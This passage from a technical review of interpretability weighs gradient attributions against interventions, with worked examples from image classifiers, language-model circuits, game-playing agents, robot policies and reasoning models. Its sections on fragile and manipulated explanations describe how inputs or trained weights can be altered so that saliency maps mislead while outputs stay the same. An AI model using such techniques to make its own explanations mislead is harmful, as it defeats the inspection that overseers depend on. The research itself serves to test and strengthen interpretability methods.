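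After randomization, the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still looked similar to the originals, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) explain the visual similarity by noting that multiplying an image by random numbers leaves it recognizable.

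Scores for neurons could have the same problem. If one neuron has an activation of 10 and the others are near 0.1, it will probably rank first by the absolute value of gradient times activation, regardless of the weights in the layers above. A researcher can test for this by randomizing the weights only in those layers, which leaves the neurons' activations unchanged, and checking whether the ranking changes.

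Later papers questioned the checks themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on tasks built so that each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticized the version of the check that randomizes layers starting from the output.

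Passing the checks shows only that a score depends on the weights or the labels. Reversing the sign of every gradient would leave all the correlations in the checks unchanged, so the reversed gradients would pass too, although they would give the wrong direction for every effect. Gupta and Arora made gradient times input pass by adding a filter that keeps a pixel only if the chosen label gives it a more extreme score than any other label does. With random weights, the chosen label rarely gives a pixel the most extreme score, so the map goes almost blank and counts as changed. This doesn't show whether the pixels the filter keeps in a trained network affect its decision.

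### Tiny input changes

An adversary can exploit unstable gradients. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images imperceptibly so that the classifier gave the same label but the saliency map highlighted different regions. Their attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most changes the map, and keeps only images that the classifier still gives the original label. It worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the many bends in a deep network's decision boundary. Near a bend, a tiny change to the image can change the gradient's direction.

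Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could make the map show almost anything, including the words "this explanation was manipulated", while keeping the network's label the same and its output approximately constant.

Both papers attacked maps of input pixels. The result applies only partly to internal neurons, because a neuron's gradient depends on the nonlinearities in the layers above it. An early neuron has nearly as many above it as a pixel does. A neuron in the last hidden layer has none if no normalization follows, so changing the image cannot alter its gradient for a logit difference. Changing the image can still alter the neuron's activation, and therefore the gradient times the change in activation.

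### Networks altered to mislead

Whoever trains the network can manipulate its gradients without changing the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a classifier can be altered so that its saliency maps resemble any chosen target while its class probabilities stay the same on all the data. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) did this to Grad-CAM with a very small loss of accuracy. Because Grad-CAM uses gradients at an internal layer, that result applies directly to hidden activations. The altered VGG19 of Lerma and Lucas does too, although their method relied on shifting all the logits by the same amount.

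Retraining may also change how the network reaches its decisions, in which case a different map could be correct. The driving policy shows both possibilities. Suppose again that the brake-light neuron g equals h in every recorded drive, and that h is exactly 0 or 1 in all of them. The developer could replace z = 4h − 2 with either of these:

- z = 4g − 2
- z = 4(3h² − 2h³) − 2.

In every recorded drive, both versions behave exactly like the original and have a gradient of zero with respect to h. In the version that uses g, the zero is correct, because the policy no longer uses h. In the version with the cubic, the curve is flat at h = 0 and h = 1 but climbs in between, so changing h from 1 to 0 still lowers z by 4. Intervening on h therefore reveals a difference between the versions that the gradient in recorded situations doesn't show.

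### Variation between prompts

Scores also vary between ordinary prompts, without an adversary. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation for connections between components in GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's exact patching effect was often about half its average, while the standard deviation of the gradient estimate was often larger than the estimate's average.

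If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to their average, about one prompt in six would get a score with the wrong sign, compared with about one in 44 if the standard deviation were half the average. Some of the variation is real, because the component does more on some prompts than on others, and the gradient estimate adds to it.

They then checked whether circuits found with integrated gradients stayed the same when the prompts changed. They measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table shows averages over three models and the tasks they tested.

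| What changed | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Prompts drawn again from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.56 |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than new datasets did, perhaps partly because resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the distinct prompts each time.

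Settings mattered even more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, one configuration added the scores and replaced activations with averages, while another took the median score and replaced activations with values from a contrasting prompt. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared only 3, yet reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%.

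Some of this instability comes from the cutoff that turns scores into a circuit, because a connection just above the cutoff can drop out after a tiny change in its score. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that counting all connections equally may hide a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets.

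Two other papers found similar sensitivity. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the names in the name-completion prompts changed the circuit that attribution patching found, although the method involves no randomness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rewording a task's template often changes the circuit. It also reports that, for the same amount of computation, results from a conductance-based method vary less between samples of prompts than results from the usual integrated gradients.

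### Averaging over situations

A single gradient may be unrepresentative, so a claim about what a neuron generally does needs an average over many prompts. For n independent prompts, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √n. Getting it down to 10% of the average takes 25 prompts if the standard deviation is half the average, and 100 if the two are equal. More prompts don't remove systematic errors, such as those from curvature, because if every estimate is half the true effect, the average is too.

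Averaging signed gradients can also make an important neuron look irrelevant. Suppose a neuron with activation c is active when a traffic light has just changed. It adds 4c to the logit difference for braking if the light is now red and subtracts 4c if the light is now green. Over equal numbers of red and green lights, the gradients of +4 and −4 average to zero, even though the neuron affects the decision every time. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where a white ball on a dark background has positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones.

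Averaging absolute values gives this neuron a score of 4, but noise also raises the score. A neuron with no effect, whose estimates follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, scores 0.8. It is better to keep the signs and average separately within each kind of situation, here red and green lights. If the researcher doesn't know the relevant kinds in advance, a neuron with a small signed average and a large absolute one is a good candidate for intervention in individual situations.

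In activation patching, the replacement value differs between situations, so the gradient has to be multiplied by the change in activation in each situation before averaging. Suppose a neuron has a gradient of 4 and a change in activation of 1 in half the situations, and a gradient of −4 and a change of −1 in the other half. Its estimated effect is 4 every time, so the average is 4. Averaging the gradients and the changes separately gives zero for each, and so a product of zero. Ernst and colleagues could safely average first because they added the same amount to a neuron on every prompt.

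## Experiments on game-playing and robot agents

Researchers have compared gradients with interventions far less often in game-playing agents and robots than in language models. Some have used gradients to explain what these agents do, and others have changed the agents' internal activations and observed the effects, but few have done both to the same network.

### Claims from saliency maps

An early use of gradients in game-playing agents was to make saliency maps, which highlight parts of the screen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for conclusions drawn from saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents' behavior in 11 of them. All 46 claims treated the highlighted region as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the behavior. Only 3 had further experimental evidence, which for one of them was more saliency maps from other runs of the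 game. Gradient maps were the basis for 21 of the claims, and none of those 21 had a follow-up experiment. The rest used maps made by blurring or masking parts of the image, or from the network's attention weights.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They used versions of two Atari games that let them change the state of the game, for instance by moving an object, while still producing normal-looking screens.

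In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents are popularly thought to play well by learning to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and a saliency map did highlight the tunnel. When the bricks were shifted sideways, the highlight grew weaker if the tunnel moved left and stronger if it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the highlight either. If the agent recognized tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel, so these results are good evidence against a general tunnel detector. However, the experiment measured only the map, not where the agent aimed.

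The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score, so the researchers reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. The highlighting hardly changed, but the agent's reward did, and it played worse when the score jumped around. Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in highlighting and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but not which changes to the score would matter.

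The third claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close, because nearby enemies seemed brighter on the map. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation between distance and brightness was between −0.06 and 0.04, so the apparent pattern came from how people interpreted the maps.

These maps are about pixels, so the results don't measure how well gradients identify important neurons. But a neuron's gradient also needs a label to explain anything, and that label can be wrong even if the gradient is right.

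### Internal variables with readable names

Labels are less of a problem if the network's designers build them in. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Atari agents with two parts. A neural network converts the last four frames into the coordinates of the objects on the screen, and a set of short equations converts the coordinates into logits. Each coordinate is therefore an internal activation with a known meaning, such as the height of the ball in the latest frame.

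To explain a decision, the language model GPT-4 is given the equations, the coordinates, and the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to each coordinate. Computing this gradient is almost exactly the gradient test. The table shows the gradients for one Pong decision, in which the agent moved its paddle up.

| Coordinate | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 (latest) | Sum |
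|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, vertical | 0.0003 | −0.0004 | −0.0008 | 0.0007 | −0.0003 |
| Ball, horizontal | −0.0004 | −0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Opponent's paddle, vertical | 0.0209 | 0.0167 | −0.0026 | −0.0009 | 0.034 |
| Agent's paddle, vertical | −0.0139 | 0.0049 | 0.0458 | −0.0494 | −0.013 |

All the coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the screen, so the gradients share a unit, which is rarely true of gradients with respect to neurons. Luo and colleagues conclude that the decision is more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, and suggest that the agent is exploiting the opponent's fixed way of playing. The gradients support the claim about sensitivity in this situation. Summing an object's gradients over all four frames gives the effect of shifting it slightly in every frame, and this sum is also far larger in magnitude for the opponent's paddle than for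 the ball. For the agent's own paddle, the large gradients in frames 3 and 4 nearly cancel, so the policy responds mostly to the paddle's movement between those frames. The gradients don't show whether the agent exploits its opponent, and testing that would require changing how the opponent plays.

The gradients are a poor guide to the size of an effect. The largest, −0.049, implies that moving the agent's paddle across the whole screen in frame 4 would make "up" only about 5% less likely. Yet one of the equations for "up" contains −8.2 times that coordinate. The gradient is probably small because the policy was already confident in "up", since the gradient of a log-probability includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the action's probability. If that term were the coordinate's only route to the action, a gradient of −0.049 would mean that p was about 0.994, and changing the coordinate from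 0 to 1 would lower p to about 0.04. The policy also has a second equation for "up" that depends less on this coordinate, which would make the drop smaller, but the 5% estimate is probably still far too low.

The predicted coordinates are also questionable. They put the agent's paddle at the bottom of the screen for three frames and at the top in the fourth, a jump that Luo and colleagues attribute to prediction errors. Nine of the 16 coordinates are exactly 0 or 1, presumably because the program clips them to that range. If so, the gradient with respect to an earlier neuron could be zero because of the clipping, even though the gradient with respect to the coordinate isn't. Luo and colleagues leave a quantitative evaluation of the explanations to future research.

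*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) labels ordinary neurons in agents that land a simulated spacecraft or play blackjack. These agents estimate a value for each action instead of a probability. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the method searches for the logical formula that best matches the situations in which the neuron is active. One neuron in the lander agent is active almost exactly when both legs touch the ground, with an overlap of 0.984 out of 1.

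To check that the labels were causal, they changed the situation so that a label no longer applied. Moving the lander from the right of the landing pad to the left turned off a neuron labeled as detecting that the lander was on the right, and the agent fired its main engine instead of its left one. Changing a blackjack hand from 20 to 14 turned off a neuron labeled as detecting hands of 17 or more, and the agent drew a card instead of stopping.

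This test changes the input, and therefore the activation of every neuron that responds to it. Any sensible player draws more readily on 14 than on 20, whatever that neuron does. A test of the neuron would leave the hand at 20 and set only that neuron's activation to zero.

The published weights supply most of what this test needs. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the gradient of the difference in value between the two actions is the difference between the neuron's two output weights. For the neuron that detects high hands, the weights are 0.37 for stopping and 0.16 for drawing, a difference of 0.21. Its activation was 2.04, so setting it to zero would reduce the advantage of stopping by 0.43, which would change the agent's choice only if the advantage was smaller than that. Another neuron detects a strong dealer card. Changing the card from 9 to 5 turned this neuron off and reversed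 the agent's choice, but turning off the neuron alone would change the difference in value by only 0.13.

A third neuron has weights of −0.148 for stopping and −0.268 for drawing. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as lowering the estimated value of hands that are almost lost. That describes its effect on each value separately, but the same subtraction shows that it favors stopping over drawing by 0.12 per unit of activation.

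### Attribution and editing in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent jumps over saws and dodges moving enemies to reach a coin, which is the only reward. In 2020, researchers analyzed a network that had learned to finish all but about 1 in 200 levels. The network takes one small image at a time as input and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions, along with a value that estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for the time it takes.

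They applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, with zero as the baseline. They attributed the value function's output rather than the probability of any action, so a positive score means that a component raised the agent's estimate of its success.

The researchers then combined the layer's channels, each the output of one filter, into a few features. Most of these were close to a single channel. The researchers labeled each feature by looking at the images that activated it most, and found features for saws, coins and enemies moving left.

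The scores helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. The value once fell from 94% to 85% for a single frame because the saw feature responded to the agent itself as it crouched against a mottled background. This error was too brief to affect the agent's actions, so a component can matter for the value in a frame without mattering for the action.

Some scores had unexpected signs. In one frame, the saw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it. The researchers' best guess is that the network divides credit among things that usually appear together. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of a level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The wall's negative score would then be correct, even though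 walls are a good sign in the game, because removing only the wall's signal would raise the value. In frames with extreme outputs, many features had large scores of both signs, which the researchers could not explain well.

They then made the agent blind to a feature by editing the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored it. Because most features were close to a single channel, this was almost the same as permanently setting that channel to zero. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of each failure.

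| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had large, specific effects. Removing the saw feature made failures at saws 34 times as common, while other failures stayed about as rare as before. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased failures from right-moving ones, but this may not be a side effect, because enemies can change direction.

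The last row shows how much the saw edit missed. Making the saws invisible added 31.8 percentage points of failures, while removing the feature added 12.4, or 39% as many. The agent must therefore have other ways to detect saws. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50% before it harmed other abilities. Attribution found a component that mattered but not all the components that did the same job, which is the redundancy problem in a trained agent. However, the 39% doesn't measure the feature's share of saw detection, because an agent that detects saws only half as well may still avoid most of them.

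The experiment confirms the feature's label and its importance for behavior, but it doesn't check the scores, because the researchers didn't compare a feature's score in a frame with the change in value from ablating the feature there. They measured failures, which depend on the agent's actions over a whole level, while the scores concerned the value in one frame. The edit probably worked because the same channels feed both the value and action outputs.

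The attributions also looked much less sensible in agents trained on only 100 levels. These agents completed about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% for agents trained on 100,000. Two researchers judged 4 to 53% of the features in the 100-level agents interpretable, compared with 70 to 96% in the better-trained agents. One of their criteria was whether the attributions made sense, for instance by giving no credit to background objects. But an agent that has memorized its levels may use the background to tell where it is, so an attribution that looks strange could still describe a badly trained agent accurately.

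### Steering agents without gradients

Other researchers started with interventions. In 2023, a group studied a network that guides a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was later placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top right.

The group recorded the activations of a layer halfway through the network with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting the difference from the layer's activations in later runs often made the mouse behave as if there were no cheese. They could also attract the mouse to another place by raising a few activations in channels that track the cheese. One researcher estimated informally that changing about 11 of the layer's 32,768 activations could redirect the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%.

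The group described one of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, while a reader thought it more likely represented the mouse's belief about where the cheese was. Changing the channel's activation would redirect the mouse under either description, so the intervention shows that the channel can control the mouse's action, but not which description is correct.

Two papers from 2025 studied agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. Both agents use a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one move to the next. In each layer, the activations form grids that match the board.

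In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They then added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to make the agent take a long route when a short one was available. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, while random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the gap for boxes was much smaller (56.2% against 31.5%), so the success rate alone would overstate the effect of the probes' vectors.

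Bush and colleagues avoided attribution methods, including gradients, because these can depend on subjective interpretation, citing Atrey and colleagues. That criticism applies when people interpret an attribution map, but not when they use a gradient to make a numerical prediction that an intervention can prove wrong.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels represent the planned moves, so probes weren't necessary. They inspected all 96 channels in their network and labeled 75. In the box-movement channels, high activation on a square means the agent plans to push a box off it in a particular direction. Agent-movement channels represent the agent's own path in the same way. Other channels extract the next action from these plans, first at the agent's square and then across the whole board, where the final layers use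 it.

The researchers then changed channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. The table gives the success rate over 10,000 moves.

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
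| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The channels with the highest scores come just before the output, so their scores are the least surprising. They show where the network stores its choice rather than where it makes it. The probes did worse than the channels, which the researchers attribute to the probes also weighting channels that merely correlate with the plan.

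The agent-movement channels scored only 53.2% because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where it was. As with the traffic-light neuron, it would be better to average separately, here over moves with and without a push.

In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased only what a channel had carried over from the previous move, then let the network recompute its activation from the current board. This removes the stored plan but keeps the activations closer to their normal values than setting them to zero would. Erasing all 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 channels that don't hold paths reduced it by 10.5%.

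Two details of this network suggest where the gradient test would go wrong. First, the path channels use negative activations to mark obstacles, so zero isn't a neutral reference value for them. In one level, the researchers made the activations near a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Setting those activations to zero would also have removed information about the obstacle.

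Second, channels for different directions suppress one another. When two routes for a box were equally good, the channel with slightly higher activation soon turned the other one off. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both stayed active. The suppressed channel may therefore work like the backup neuron in the driving policy, which the gradient test did not detect.

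### Gradient estimates and patching in robot models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) directly compared attribution patching with actual patching in two robot policies, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the whole instruction. They then patched the output of the attention step in each layer of the part of the model that generates movements.

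Both models start from random noise and turn it into movements by repeatedly predicting which way to adjust it, rather than outputting a probability for each action. Wulff and Cangelosi differentiated the squared error of this prediction, measured against a recorded demonstration of the task.

In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.946, and the rank correlation was 0.972. In π0.5, they were 0.089 and 0.097, so the estimates were nearly useless. The worst errors came from reversed directions. In four layers, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the actual effects were negative and at least 38 times as large in magnitude. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25.

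Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that effects in π0.5 pass through more nonlinear steps, or that reversing a direction crosses a threshold or reaches a saturated region. The two models also receive the instruction differently. GR00T N1.7 has separate attention layers for it, while the movement part of π0.5 shares its attention with the language model. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is the cause. The gradient estimate is also known to be less reliable for large components, and here each component was a whole layer's attention output. Component size can't be the full explanation, though, because the estimates for the same kind of component were excellent in GR00T N1.7.

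The failure also weakens some of the paper's other conclusions. The evidence that changing verbs matters slightly more than changing nouns in π0.5 comes from gradient estimates that barely track the actual effects. The conclusion that early layers respond most to the instruction is more secure, because actual patching also supports it.

The table shows what each study measured and what it changed.

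| Study | Gradient | Intervention | Compared at the same place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrey and colleagues | Logits, with respect to pixels | State of the game | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Log-probability of the action, with respect to object coordinates | None | No |
| CoinRun | Value, with respect to a hidden layer | Weights that read selected features | Partly: same features, but not the sizes of the effects |
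| Maze network | None | Activations | No |
| Bush and colleagues | None | Directions in the activations | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | None | Channels | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | None, though the output weights provide one | Input | No |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | Prediction error, with respect to layer outputs | The same layer outputs | Yes, for whole layers |

None of these studies compared the gradient of an action's probability with an intervention on the same individual neuron. The Sokoban network would be a good first test because researchers already know what most of its channels do. A clear prediction is that the gradients for the agent-movement channels should be close to zero while the agent is pushing a box and larger when it isn't.

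## Decisions that unfold over many steps

Driving a route or writing out a solution takes a long series of actions, and each action changes the policy's next input. The one-step test covers only one of these actions. A neuron can also matter because it affects later actions, and an ordinary backward pass captures only some of those effects. Methods from reinforcement learning can include the rest, but their estimates are noisier, and researchers have rarely checked them against interventions.

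### Routes to later actions

One way a neuron can affect a later action is through the network's memory. Suppose a pedestrian disappears from a self-driving car's view behind a parked van. A neuron m becomes active, has no effect on what the car does now, and keeps its value in memory. At the next step, the logit difference for braking is 4m − 2. With m = 1, the gradient of the braking probability with respect to m is 0 at the first step and 0.42 at the second. Backpropagation can compute both gradients because the memory is part of the network's computation. It can do the same in a language model, where later tokens draw on earlier activations through attention.

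A neuron can also affect later decisions through the actions the model takes. If a neuron makes a language model more likely to write "wait", the model may recheck its work and reach a different answer. A backward pass from the answer misses this effect because it treats "wait" as a fixed input, since choosing a token is not differentiable.

The last route runs through the environment. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a game-playing agent, gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The light then activates the agent's visual neurons, although no connection in the network leads from the action to those neurons. Most environments aren't differentiable, so backpropagation stops at the incoming image.

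Suppose the car can edge out from behind the van to get a better view. The logit difference for edging out is 2e − 2, where e is another neuron's activation, so at e = 1 the car edges out half the time. If it does, it sees the pedestrian and brakes with probability 0.88. If it doesn't, it brakes with probability 0.12. At e = 1, the probability of edging out rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of e, so the overall probability of braking rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.12) = 0.38 per unit. A backward pass from the braking probability at the second step gives e a gradient of zero, because the pass treats the second image as a fixed input.

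### Weighting log-probabilities by reward

Reinforcement learning gets around both obstacles with the score-function identity. Let τ be an episode (a complete sequence of observations and actions), R(τ) its reward, and P(τ; h) its probability when the neuron has activation h. The expected reward is

J(h) = Σ_τ P(τ; h) R(τ).

Once an episode is fixed, so is its reward, and only the probabilities depend on h. Writing each probability's gradient as the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, as for softmax, gives

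∂J/∂h = Σ_τ P(τ; h) R(τ) ∂log P(τ; h)/∂h = E[R(τ) ∂log P(τ; h)/∂h].

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's responses depend on the actions but not directly on h, so their terms have zero gradient, which leaves

∂J/∂h = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∂log π(a_t | s_t; h)/∂h],

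where a_t is the action at step t and s_t is everything the policy has observed by then. A researcher can therefore run many episodes, differentiate the log-probabilities of the actions taken, multiply by each episode's reward, and average. The environment itself never has to be differentiable.

The one-step test is a special case. In the original driving policy, let the reward be 1 for braking and 0 for continuing. With an obstacle ahead, the log-probability gradients are 0.48 for braking and −3.5 for continuing, so the expected value of the reward times the gradient is 0.88 × 1 × 0.48 + 0.12 × 0 × (−3.5) = 0.42. This is the gradient of the braking probability, because the expected reward equals the probability of braking.

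The identity also gives the effect that the backward pass missed. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to e is 1 if the car edges out and −1 if it doesn't. The average rewards in these two cases are 0.88 and 0.12, so the effect is 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.38.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) shows how to combine the two approaches for networks that mix ordinary computation with sampling, including agents with memory. The method needs only a simple change to backpropagation.

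### Baselines and variance

The identity holds for the average over all possible episodes, but an estimate from a few sampled episodes can be far off. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes that score-function estimates tend to have much higher variance than derivatives taken through the computation.

The usual remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the average gradient of the log-probability is zero. In the braking example, 0.88 × 0.48 and 0.12 × 3.5 are both about 0.42, so the two actions' contributions to the average cancel.

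Suppose the reward were 101 for braking and 100 for continuing. The true gradient would still be 0.42, but single-sample estimates would have a standard deviation of about 130. Subtracting the average reward reduces the standard deviation to about 1. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues call the average reward a good choice in practice (*PIPPS*, 2018).

It isn't always good, however. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.15 without a baseline and 0.99 with the average reward as the baseline. *Collective is different* (2025) gives the formula for the best constant,

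c* = E[R S²] / E[S²],

where S is the gradient of the log-probability. This works out to 1 − p = 0.12 here, and with that baseline every sample gives exactly 0.42. The average reward does badly because continuing is rare but has a very large log-probability gradient.

### Integrated Policy Gradient

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, apply the identity to language models that solve problems in writing. Each token is an action, and the reward depends on the complete solution. They combine the identity with integrated gradients, so the score of neuron i is

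Σ_t (h_(t,i) − h′_(t,i)) ∫₀¹ E[A_t ∂log π(a_t | s_t; h′_t + α(h_t − h′_t))/∂h_(t,i)] dα.

Here h_t is the layer's activations at token t, and h′_t is the reference value, which is zero in the main experiments. The advantage A_t measures how much better a solution did than others to the same question. It is computed by sampling three or five solutions per question, subtracting the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The integral is approximated with ten steps.

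The "neurons" here are single entries in the model's running total of layer outputs. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over a set of questions and selected the highest-scoring neurons. They multiplied these neurons' activations by a factor above 1 at every token to enhance reasoning, and set the activations to zero to suppress it. They also scored sparse autoencoder features the same way.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy in percent after enhancement.

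| What they enhanced | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| Random neurons | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| Neurons with the largest activations | 82.6 | 63.4 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Neurons linked to arithmetic words | 82.3 | 62.2 | 13.3 | 24.2 |
| Features linked to words such as "wait" | 83.3 | 64.0 | 13.3 | 25.8 |
| A direction from contrasting prompts | 83.9 | 62.6 | 16.7 | 28.8 |
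| Neurons chosen by integrated gradients | 82.9 | 64.4 | 13.3 | 29.3 |
| Neurons chosen by estimated Shapley values | 83.5 | 64.8 | 13.3 | 30.3 |
| Neurons chosen by AttnLRP, a modified backward pass | 83.6 | 64.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Neurons chosen by Integrated Policy Gradient | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Features chosen by Integrated Policy Gradient | 84.8 | 66.0 | 20.0 | 35.4 |

The most informative comparison is with integrated gradients, Shapley values and AttnLRP, which Li and colleagues applied to the same sampled solutions. They held the text fixed and scored neurons by their effect on the log-probability of the answer, so the scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens are sampled. Integrated Policy Gradient beat the best of these methods on every benchmark, but only by about 13 questions on GSM8K, 5 on MATH-500, 1 on AIME and 6 on GPQA. The methods also had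 different objectives, so including the effect through sampled tokens may not explain even this small lead.

AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 10% to 20% means six correct answers instead of three. Enhancing random neurons gave five correct answers. On Llama, enhancing random neurons scored slightly higher on GPQA than enhancing the chosen ones (27.8% versus 27.3%).

The choice of reward mattered on GPQA. Enhancing neurons selected with a reward model that rates the quality of solutions gave 35.4%. Using plain correctness as the reward gave 26.8%, no better than enhancing random neurons in the main experiment. A reward model also changes what a neuron's score means, because the score then measures the neuron's influence on that model's rating of the solution.

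Suppression had much larger effects. On GSM8K, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 82% to 11%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it only to 79%. But suppression may have damaged much more than reasoning. Llama's accuracy on GPQA fell to 0%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the suppressed model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

The same method can target other behavior if the reward changes. Using a reward based on text length, Li and colleagues found neurons that control how long DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reasons. Raising the scaling factor for these neurons from 0.5 to 2 shortened the average GSM8K solution from 2,777 tokens to 1,795, while accuracy rose from 73% to 79%.

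### Assumptions behind the scores

Li and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the difference in expected reward between the actual activations and the reference. Their proof uses a new set of solutions at each point on the path, sampled from the model with its activations set to that point. But the scoring formula above uses the same solutions at every point, all sampled from the unmodified model.

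In the driving policy, moving h from 0 to 1 raises the probability of braking by 0.76. Sampling new actions at each point along the path gives this value. Reusing actions sampled at h = 1 gives 1.76, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline lowers the estimate to 0.42, which equals the gradient at h = 1 times the change in h, so averaging along the path has corrected none of the error from the softmax's curvature. Reusing actions also makes the estimate depend on the baseline, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero only when the actions are sampled from the policy whose gradient is being taken.

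The formula also pairs each activation with the token produced at the same step, so it includes the activation's effect on that token and, through the token, on everything written later. But it leaves out the activation's effect on later tokens through attention, which is the model's memory. In the pedestrian example, m would therefore get no credit at the first step. Differentiating the log-probability of the whole solution would include the effect through attention.

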